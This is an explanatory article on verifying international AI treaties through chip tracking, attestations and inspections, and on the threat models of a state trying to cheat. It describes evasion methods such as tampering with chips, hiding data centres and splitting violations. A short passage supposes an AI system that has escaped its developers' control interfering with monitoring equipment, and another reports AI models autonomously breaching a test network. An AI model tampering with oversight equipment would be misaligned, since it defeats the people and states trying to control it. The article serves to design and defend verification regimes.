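# Adversary assumptions and tamper resistance in AI treaty verification

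## What does verifying an AI treaty involve?

Verification of an international AI agreement is how states find out whether the other parties are keeping it. The practice comes from arms control, above all from nuclear treaties, and has only recently been applied to AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025. Most proposals concern large-scale AI, meaning the training of the most capable models and their mass deployment. Researchers see the gravest shared dangers there, such as easier access to weapons of mass destruction or a loss of human control, and both require industrial facilities that an outsider can inspect.

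Governments have so far agreed to much less than these proposals would verify. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents, but neither decision came with a clear account of which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human's involvement, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

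A much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the same two countries cap the scale of AI training. The caps are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a training run, and the parties would monitor compliance by tracking AI chips and checking what the chips do. Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other.

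A state that slows its own AI work while a rival presses on may end up weaker and no safer, since a dangerous system built abroad would still threaten it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how contested one-sided restraint is by quoting an interview in which US Vice President Vance, asked about pausing, worried that China might not pause too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Reliable information about the rival's conduct can make mutual restraint possible, because each state can then make its own restraint depend on the other's. Harack and colleagues cite the late Cold War, when new ways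 of checking missiles made more agreements realistic and helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

Inspectors can count missiles, but a limit on AI applies to computations. A satellite picture of a data centre does not show which program is running inside.

### Why chips are the point of control

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into three components: rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. One way to write the rules is to set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. The parties must then verify how anyone uses compute beyond that amount, which requires knowing where the AI chips are.

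A verifier could in principle track inputs to frontier AI other than chips, such as data, algorithms, electricity, cooling water and skilled staff. Baker and colleagues compared AI inputs by how narrowly each serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity and water have many other uses, so an inspector tracking them would have to pry into activities unrelated to AI. High-end AI chips do fairly well on both criteria because they are specialised and a large training run needs thousands of them, housed in buildings full of power and cooling equipment.

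The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), adds that a government can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm, and that engineers can measure compute in agreed units. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so controlling them would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

Monitoring compute has limits as a way to verify a treaty. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because a much lower threshold would cover hardware in private homes. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. Any threshold also becomes less effective over time, because chips become more numerous and algorithms improve, so a given capability needs less hardware each year. They doubt that any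 regime could hold a capability back indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI while states prepare defences. Harack and colleagues make a more pessimistic assumption, that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

### Prover, verifier and the four subgoals

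The literature on AI treaties borrows two terms from computer science, where the prover makes a claim and the verifier checks it. In a treaty, the prover is usually a state, which answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a rival government or an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In a bilateral deal, each state plays both roles. The United States and China, for example, would check each other's data centres, so the same arrangements would have to convince each government as a verifier and protect its secrets well enough for it to accept them as a prover.

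Some verification needs no cooperation, since states already watch each other with satellites and spies. In cooperative verification, the prover first declares, through channels that protect its secrets, which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has run on them, including the code, the data and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The verifier then tests the declaration. Responding to a state caught cheating is a matter for enforcement, which is separate from verification. But a prover that refuses a check would probably draw the same suspicion as a state that turns away nuclear inspectors.

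The IAEA asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues started from that pair of questions and arrived at four subgoals, each of which answers a different way of cheating:

1. Declared uses are reported accurately. The prover really did the training or ran the service that it described, with the model, data and code that it named.
2. Declared uses comply with the rules. An honest report can still describe a violation, such as the release of a model that never had a required safety test.
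3. Known data centres have no undeclared uses. A cluster may perform all the work that its owner reported and some forbidden work besides.
4. There are no hidden data centres. The prover may have gathered chips at a secret site, or scattered them over many small ones.

If a verifier could establish all four subgoals, it would know that the prover had not used AI chips on a large scale in breach of the agreement. But a cheater has to defeat only one, and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. Perfect records from every declared chip would be of little use if a state could run a large secret cluster underground. The estimate does not account for a cheater who combines small violations across several subgoals, so they suggest a stricter threshold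 for each subgoal, perhaps half the overall limit, to leave a margin. Some rules do not require all four subgoals. A cap on how many chips a state may own, for instance, requires only the search for hidden data centres, because the cap applies regardless of what the chips do.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues identified more than twenty verification methods and grouped the most promising into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals, so one layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and using several layers would provide backup.

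- On-chip security features: functions built into the AI chips record what the chips compute, for later analysis in confidence.
- Network taps: devices on the cables copy or fingerprint the data that pass between chips or servers, and the verifier compares these records with the declared work.
- Analog sensors: instruments measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions to estimate how much the chips computed, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the totals agree.
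- Whistleblower programmes: confidential channels, regular contact with inspectors and financial rewards encourage employees to report violations.
- Interviews: inspectors question staff about a narrow, agreed set of facts and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence: each state's agencies search for violations with informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations, whether or not the prover cooperates.

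Experts disagree about how soon the technical layers could work. In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that a cheater could probably get round chips, taps and sensors until research had made substantial progress. They thought the three layers based on people could start much earlier, but could not say how reliable those layers would be. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation were not verifiable at the time, but would be after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on verification hardware for use between states. The most optimistic thought it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought this was completely impossible.

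### Hashes, keys and attestations

Much of this verification relies on a few tools from cryptography and chip design. The simplest is the cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that a program computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a slight change to the file produces a different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash.

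A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. A prover can hand over the hash of a training record without revealing the record, and cannot swap in another version later. (In practice, the prover mixes in a secret random number so that the verifier cannot guess the contents and test the guess.) In Cankaya and colleagues' design for a whole data centre, network taps hash everything that enters or leaves, and the verifier keeps only the hashes. The verifier may later challenge the prover to submit the original data behind some of these hashes to a secure facility, which checks whether the data match the hashes and whether the work they describe was permitted.

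A hash identifies a file's contents but doesn't show where the file came from. To show that, a chip needs a device key, a secret number stored inside it. The chip uses the key to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that device key and that the message hasn't changed since.

With secure boot, a chip checks its system software (its firmware and operating system) at start-up and doesn't load it unless it has been approved. The chip's vendor normally gives this approval, though Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties to a treaty could transfer that power to the verifier. Since system software controls the chip's later behaviour, the approved version could include a routine that logs every job.

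An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or what it has run. To attest to its software, a chip hashes its firmware and signs the hash, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the approved version.

Suppose a state declares that it trained a model with certain code and data. Secure boot has loaded the approved logging software on the chip that did the training. The software hashes the code, the data and the finished model. The verifier supplies a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip signs the three hashes together with the nonce. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, and the nonce shows that the signed statement is not a copy of an old one. When the state later submits its files to a secure facility for testing, comparing their hashes with the signed ones shows whether they are the files from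 the original job.

A state might still withhold the statement about a forbidden job. One remedy Baker and colleagues propose is for the chip to keep a protected count of the statements it has signed. If the count is 41 and the state has handed over 40 statements, one is missing. All of this works only if the device key stays secret and the software stays in place. Someone who extracted the key could sign false statements on any computer, and the signatures would pass every check.

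Confidential computing is useful when two parties each have something to hide. It uses hardware features that prevent even the machine's operator from seeing or altering a computation. One party might supply an AI model and the other a set of test questions, both encrypted, for a program that both have read in advance. The chip runs that program, releases only the result, and signs a statement that this program produced it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers such exchanges ready for use at scale with commercial models, but would not rely on them against a great power. In its *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expresses similar doubts about existing AI chips.

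### The owner as attacker

Ordinary computer security protects an owner from outsiders. A bank worried about thieves owns its servers, guards the building, chooses its suppliers and vets its staff. A treaty verifier has none of these advantages, because the suspected attacker owns the chips, controls the building and the electricity supply, employs the technicians, and can take a chip to a laboratory and open it. The secret device key in the example above is therefore in the possession of the party with the strongest reason to extract it.

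Confidential computing partly resembles this situation, since it is most often used to shield a customer's data from the cloud company that runs the machine. But the customer still trusts the firm that designed the chip. Baker and colleagues consider a government that can direct the chip's designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to work together against the verifier. Many of the computer security specialists they interviewed said this differed from their usual threat models, the assumptions about who will attack a system and how.

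The verifier of an AI treaty therefore cannot rely on several familiar shortcuts. A buyer who trusts a chip's designer does not need to check that the finished circuit matches the published design. An operator who trusts the chip's built-in performance counters does not need a separate power meter, and programmers have little reason to suspect code they wrote themselves. The verifier has to check each of these points independently, on machines in the other side's territory. Unlike a cloud customer, however, it can be given the right under a treaty to send inspectors into the building.

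## What kind of cheating state do the research agendas assume?

Besides owning the hardware, a cheating state would have other advantages over the verifier, including money, laboratories, intelligence agencies and authority over the companies on its territory. Research on AI treaties generally assumes that the adversary is a state, but descriptions of that state vary, and a safeguard that works against one version may fail against another.

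### The powers of a cheating state

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists ways the owner of AI chips could exploit physical possession of them. The proposed guarantees, called flexHEGs, would seal each chip in a protected enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. The owner could exploit a bug in the device's firmware, or disguise a forbidden computation so that the checking software misclassifies it. The owner could also open the enclosure, image the circuits with laboratory equipment and reset the counter that records how many operations the chip has performed. Or it could leave every enclosure intact and secretly connect two clusters that the verifier believes are separate, so that they could share one large training run.

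Opening a chip without destroying it takes unusual equipment, which semiconductor companies keep in failure-analysis laboratories to find out why chips break. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects a state with such a laboratory to be able to strip off a chip's packaging, place tiny probes on its wiring to read the signals, and rewrite parts of the circuit with a focused ion beam. But Ansari argues that probing or editing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state.

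The firmness of that limit depends on the state's budget. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. A billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip, more than three times the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues use as the price of an Nvidia H100. The state might run short of skilled staff and machine time before it ran short of money. Whether its budget would be enough depends on the cost of defeating each device, which Petrie and Aarne found difficult to estimate. The number of chips an attacker must tamper with also depends on the aim. Stealing confidential data may require breaking only one device, while escaping a licensing system may require a state to modify thousands or millions.

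A state with influence over suppliers could avoid working chip by chip. It could introduce a flaw during design or manufacture that affects every chip in a production run, and Ansari considers this the more serious threat from a state. A treaty could make such flaws easier to introduce, since the states under verification may help to design and build the verification devices.

A cheating state has more control over its staff than a cheating company does. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens of people took part in the technical changes that let Volkswagen's cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert attack, because its security services routinely run secret operations. It may also prevent employees from contacting the verifier.

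Cyber operations can bypass the hardware. If the devices need a central authority's approval to run, an attacker could steal that authority's keys. An attacker could also target the verifier's own software. Linux contains millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues note that researchers have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. They think a much smaller operating system, built only for verification, would be easier to secure.

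A cheating state can also practice its attacks in advance. Both sides need to examine the monitoring equipment before they trust it, so Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same open designs. A cheating state could then build exact copies, attack them in its own laboratory for as long as it liked, and use only the methods that worked, without the verifier ever seeing the failed attempts. Petrie and Aarne anticipate a version of this in a scheme where flexHEG devices authenticate a random fraction of network traffic. An attacker might use a spare device as a "canary", altering a packet to see whether the device detects the change. They therefore suggest that a device that finds a discrepancy should slow its traffic in a partly random way, so that the attacker learns little from the test.

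A state cannot learn from a replica which chips an inspector will choose next month or what checks the verifier has kept secret. This is one reason to keep some details of the system confidential, as Baker and colleagues propose, even though outside experts can then find fewer of its faults. An attack on the real system must also defeat several layers at once, whereas attackers in a laboratory can work on them one at a time.

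### RAND's five categories of attacker

Some authors describe the adversary with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report in which Nevo and colleagues at RAND considered how AI companies could prevent the theft of their models. The scale has five categories of operational capacity (OC), defined by the effort that an attacker can put into one operation:

- OC1: amateurs. One broadly capable person works for several days with up to $1,000.
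- OC2: professional hackers in search of easy targets. One person works for several weeks with up to $10,000.
- OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders. Ten experienced professionals work for several months with up to $1 million.
- OC4: the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations. A hundred people with varied skills work for a year with up to $10 million, and can draw on state resources such as intercepted communications.
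- OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A thousand people, with expertise years ahead of public research, work for years with up to $1 billion and use access that the state has built up over decades.

An OC5 operation combines hacking with human spies and physical break-ins. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine an attacker of this kind who also has physical access to the AI chips. RAND's scale describes thieves who have to get into a company's systems, whereas a treaty cheater already owns the building and everything in it. Showing that a data centre could keep out OC5 thieves would therefore do little to establish whether its owner could deceive an inspector.

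Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make a violation by such an attacker several orders of magnitude harder. One of their examples is making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so a three-month run would take over 25 years. They think weaker measures could still be useful, especially in combination.

They also warn against inferring what a state can do from what companies do now. A company may train its models in one large data centre because that is cheapest. A state that wanted to hide a training run might spread it over many small sites, even if that were much less efficient.

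### How the threat models differ

Several verification methods go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, on verifying rules about large training runs by monitoring compute. Baker and colleagues cite it for the idea of re-running random segments of a declared training run to see whether they give the declared results. Later authors have given several descriptions of the state that would try to defeat such checks.

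Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define the adversary as a party actively trying to hide data centres or training runs, and most of the evasion techniques they describe are forms of concealment. A state might build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant to mask its electricity use. It might buy equipment through shell companies, make chips domestically to avoid customs, and keep the organisation small to limit the number of potential whistleblowers. The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but the definition does not include a budget or a number of staff, so it gives little idea of how hard the state would try.

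Baker and colleagues assume a state that can make its chip and cloud companies collude, so they rule out any safeguard that depends on one of those companies being honest.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between verifying a treaty and enforcing it. For verification, they treat the state as a covert adversary, one that will attack only if it expects to stay undetected. Random inspections and foreign intelligence services limit what it can risk. If the devices are also meant to block forbidden computations, however, the state might decide to break the treaty openly. It could then have thousands of experts look for a flaw and exploit it on all its chips. A flexHEG would therefore face a much larger attack if the treaty relied on it for enforcement.

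*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview volume of the same project, calls for an enclosure that can resist even highly motivated nation states, but accepts that early versions may have to compromise on security. A treaty that came into force soon might therefore have to use devices that are less secure than the proposal's threat model requires.

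Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property that a device either has or lacks, and proposes three tiers of adversary. Commercial firms that want to avoid licensing costs would mostly attack the software, for example by modifying firmware where secure boot is weak. Well-resourced non-state groups could use commercially available tools to infer a chip's secrets from its power consumption, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. States have chip laboratories and influence over suppliers. A safeguard that is adequate for domestic regulation, where the adversary is usually a company, may be too weak for a treaty.

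| Threat model | Powers it gives the state | What it leaves out or vague |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Hiding buildings, energy use, purchases and staff | Budget and number of staff |
| Scher and Thiergart | OC5 skills, possession of the chips, billions of dollars, backdoors added during production | Open violations, which get little attention |
| Baker and colleagues | Possession of the chips, command of designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users | Budget for the attack; small-scale uses of AI |
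| Petrie and Aarne | Possession of the chips, hundreds of specialists in secret or thousands in the open, influence over design, theft of keys, spare devices for testing | Cost of the attack per chip |
| Petrie and colleagues | High motivation and state-level means of attacking the enclosure | Which skills and resources those means include |
| Ansari | Chip laboratories, compromise of the supply chain | Budget; cost of the attack per chip |

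The models are compatible, and a cautious verifier would assume the cheating state has all of these powers. The models' main weakness is that they lack numbers. An engineer can test an enclosure against a team of a given size with given tools and six months to work, but testers given only "a highly motivated state" as the adversary can't know when they have tried hard enough.

### Attacking the weakest subgoal

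Different capabilities help a state defeat different parts of a verification regime. A chip laboratory could help it falsify its attestations, while hiding a data centre requires builders, equipment and secrecy. Under Baker and colleagues' weakest-link rule, the state will attack the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught.

Suppose the verifier has a 90% chance of detecting a false report, a 95% chance of detecting a breach in an honest report, an 80% chance of detecting undeclared use of a known data centre, and a 40% chance of detecting a hidden data centre. A rational cheater would build the hidden data centre, so the regime's chance of catching the cheater is about 40%. Better chip security might raise the first figure to 99%, but the cheater's choice and the overall chance would stay the same.

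The rule assumes that expense or delay does not push the cheater towards a riskier route. If a secret data centre would take too long to build, for instance, the state might prefer to misuse a known one, and the chance of detection would then be 80%. The rule also does not hold when small violations add up to a large one. If a treaty forbids undeclared projects of 10,000 chips or more, and the verifier looks only for violations of that size, a state could secretly use 6,000 chips in its known data centres and another 6,000 at a hidden site. Each part is below the limit, but the total of 12,000 exceeds it.

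The stricter threshold that Baker and colleagues suggest halves the limit each time a verification goal divides into two. Their four subgoals come from two rounds of division, so each would have a quarter of the overall limit, or 2,500 chips in this example. Four violations just below that size would still total less than 10,000 chips. But the verifier would have to find smaller violations, and many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

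Splitting a violation can make detection more or less likely. If each half of the project has an independent 25% chance of discovery, the verifier's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. That is slightly higher than the 40% risk for a single hidden data centre. If the same informant would expose both halves or neither, the risk is only 25%.

A state or company could also split up the work on a single subgoal. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have presented the training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If the jobs ran on different cloud services, the providers would have to share information to notice the pattern.

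### What the models leave out

A threat model for a monitoring device covers only the attacks that could affect that device. The network taps in Cankaya and colleagues' design, for example, record the traffic of a data centre the verifier already knows about, so they provide no evidence about a secret one, however well they resist tampering. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in flexHEGs and would fill it by monitoring chip factories and registering all powerful AI chips with an international body.

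The same adversary could try to evade such a register. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. But millions of AI chips already exist, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally. A state could leave some out of its first declaration and keep them for later. Searching for the secret buildings might work if the agreement covered only very large sites, such as those with over 50,000 chips, but they consider this less reliable than tracking the chips. Security claims for any device in a declared data centre therefore depend on a fairly complete count of chips elsewhere.

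The AI system itself is another possible attacker. These threat models mostly concern people who work for a government or a company, although Scher and Thiergart list the new threats from highly capable AI among the core difficulties of verification. A system that had escaped its developers' control might interfere with the monitoring equipment without orders from the state, and perhaps without the state's knowledge. The threat of sanctions might deter a government from cheating, but it is hard to see how it would deter such a system. Omitting this attacker matters because loss of control is one of the dangers an AI treaty would be meant to prevent.

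### AI and the cost of an attack

RAND's scale measures attackers by their people, time and money, on the assumption that expert labour is scarce. AI is weakening that assumption for cyber operations. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network's designers had hardened it and not planted a way in. The two Astra models worked without human help and carried out original security research, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

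The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without their safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A company network also offers many more openings than a simple monitoring device with no internet connection. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could break a well-designed verification system, but much stronger evidence about the price of skilled effort. An OC3 attacker's budget of a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts at $168 each.

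This affects several of the powers described above. A state could have AI agents continuously search a copy of the verifier's software for flaws, which makes secret rehearsal easier. It would also need fewer human experts, so fewer people might reveal the plan. Smaller states could attempt operations that once required a large intelligence agency. Someone would still have to remove the chips, open the enclosures and operate the ion beam, although AI could help plan the attack and interpret the measurements.

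Verifiers can use the same tools. Baker and colleagues hope that AI will reduce the large amount of expert work now needed for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification. Petrie and colleagues would have AI systems write the verification software, and would use at least as much computing power to have other AI systems look for mistakes in it.

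Timing still favours the attacker when the target is hardware. A verifier can often correct software after finding a flaw, but Baker and colleagues note that hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. AI's ability to carry out attacks has changed much faster than that. A model first defeated the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April 2026, eight months before the report on its hardest network. A verification device built into a chip would have to withstand attack tools developed several years later, which its designers cannot test against.

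## Must verification prevent cheating, or only detect it in time?

A device that has to resist attack for years is hard to build, and how badly a treaty needs one depends on whether verification aims to prevent cheating or to detect it in time. With prevention, the chips cannot run forbidden work, so even a state that owns 100,000 of them cannot run a banned training job. Timely detection leaves the state able to cheat but lets others find out early enough to respond before the state benefits. In that case, a state might defeat a monitoring device and still gain nothing, if somebody noticed soon enough.

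### The nuclear precedent

The idea of timely detection comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections the IAEA uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, states the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material away from its declared peaceful use. Inspectors are responsible for detecting it in time, and others are responsible for stopping it.

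The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant". A group of technical advisers proposed numbers in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a bomb. For these estimates, the IAEA assumes the state has already built all the facilities it needs, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The timeliness goals are the target times for detecting a sudden diversion, and Cochran takes them from an older edition of the IAEA's glossary.

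| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

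Cochran considers the shortest conversion time realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. At that speed, a state could finish its bomb parts weeks before the one-month goal requires detection. Cochran also argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Within the conversion time, the IAEA's staff could not even prepare a report for its board and have the board inform the UN Security Council. Inspections have also been less frequent than the goals imply.

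In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the US strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The study considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé (1961) then posed the problem as a question in the title of a *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection – What?* In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Brad Roberts (2001) still called it the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

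The nuclear record is mixed. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Yet none of these weapons programmes produced a bomb before other states discovered it or the cheating state abandoned it. Patrick Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the IAEA itself has prevented a diversion in time. Slow weapons development may have protected other states as much as prompt inspection did, and an AI treaty could not count on the same delay.

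### A deadline for AI

Iklé's question adds a second period to the verifier's timetable. Timely detection works only if

detection delay + response time < critical time,

where the critical time is how long the cheater needs to turn diverted chips into a decisive violation. All three periods can be measured in days, and for a training run the critical time follows from simple arithmetic: divide the number of operations by the number of chips and by the useful operations each chip performs per second.

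Suppose the decisive violation is a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak speed. The run then needs 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. Suppose also that the verifier takes 90 days to discover the diversion and other states take another 30 days to stop the run, a total of 120 days.

| Diverted chips | Time to finish the run | Outcome |
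|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About four years | Others stop the run with more than three years to spare |
| 100,000 | 145 days | Others stop the run with 25 days to spare |
| 200,000 | 72 days | The run ends 18 days before anyone discovers it |

This verifier is too slow if the cheater has more than about 120,000 chips. With 200,000 chips, even an instant response would fail, because the cheater would finish the run before the verifier detected it. Cutting the detection delay to 30 days would leave a margin of 12 days at that size. At 100,000 chips, a month of argument over ambiguous evidence would use up the margin.

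Better algorithms and faster chips both shorten the critical time. If better algorithms halve the number of operations needed, 100,000 chips finish in 72 days and the break-even point falls to about 60,000 chips. If they cut the number to a tenth, a cluster of 10,000 chips finishes in 145 days instead of four years. Verification that is fast enough now will therefore eventually miss its deadline unless the parties lower their thresholds or speed up their inspections.

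The example counts only the computation. A real cheater would also have to install the chips and prepare the data, and would need time afterwards to benefit from the model. A cautious verifier would follow the IAEA's practice and assume the preparations were complete before the diversion began.

The IAEA can define a "significant quantity" of plutonium because a bomb needs a certain mass of it. Chips can be reused every day, so 10,000 chips will eventually do the work of 200,000. A significant quantity of chips must therefore be defined over a period of time. A small cluster is tolerable only if the verifier is likely to find it within the four years.

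### How much hidden compute can a treaty tolerate?

No verifier will find every chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect only sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more, enough for some 10,000 H100s. A state could stay below that limit by splitting 100,000 chips among a dozen sites. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no publicly known owner.

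Diversion on this scale has already happened under US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Those chips did not necessarily go to a single project, and export controls lack the inspections a treaty could provide. Still, even the lowest figure is more than twice the break-even number in the example.

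The most detailed estimate of what might stay hidden under a treaty comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

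At the speed assumed above, 1.5 million H100s would finish the example run in about ten days. Yet *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander 2026) reports a calculation by the AI Futures Project that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures can be right because they measure different violations. Under Plan A the monitored AI systems keep improving, so one large training run would not be enough for the cheater to overtake rivals with about 65 times as much compute.

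A treaty that freezes progress can tolerate much less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². A secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be 500 times the largest run allowed, and no legal model would be close to it. The low cap provides a safety margin if danger begins only at much larger runs, because the verifier then has the time between the first breach and the dangerous run to catch the cheating. A verifier with a 90-day delay could not interrupt a run that just reaches 10²⁴ operations, which takes about three days on 10,000 chips. The draft sets the cap low because nobody knows where the danger begins. It also expects models trained at the cap to become more capable as algorithms and data improve, which would reduce the margin.

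Plan A's decade also depends on algorithms. A project member told a reader that the plan increases compute but tries to hold back algorithmic progress because new algorithms would spread to hidden projects, whereas new chips would not. Critics in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubt that this is enough. One expects researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader points out that if both governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out. Alexander accepts that agreements between states that distrust each other become impossible once a university department's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Leaving one per cent of the world's compute hidden may therefore be tolerable when a treaty is signed but not several years later.

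### When detection comes too late

Some violations are complete before anyone can respond. A finished model's weights are a file, and a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If other states found the data centre and shut it down the next day, the cheater would still have the model. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its weights are public. Shutting down an unfinished training run has a smaller version of the same problem, because developers save copies as they go and can resume from the last copy on other chips. The response would therefore have to include finding the copies, and the verifier could never be sure it had found them all.

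Using a model can take much less time than training it. A state that already has a capable model could run it for a few days on declared chips to carry out a cyberattack, and the harm would be done before the first monthly inspection. Changing a model can also be quick. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute. One per cent of the example run would occupy 10,000 chips for about two weeks. The regime that Baker and colleagues describe covers months of work on thousands of chips, so violations this brief fall largely outside it.

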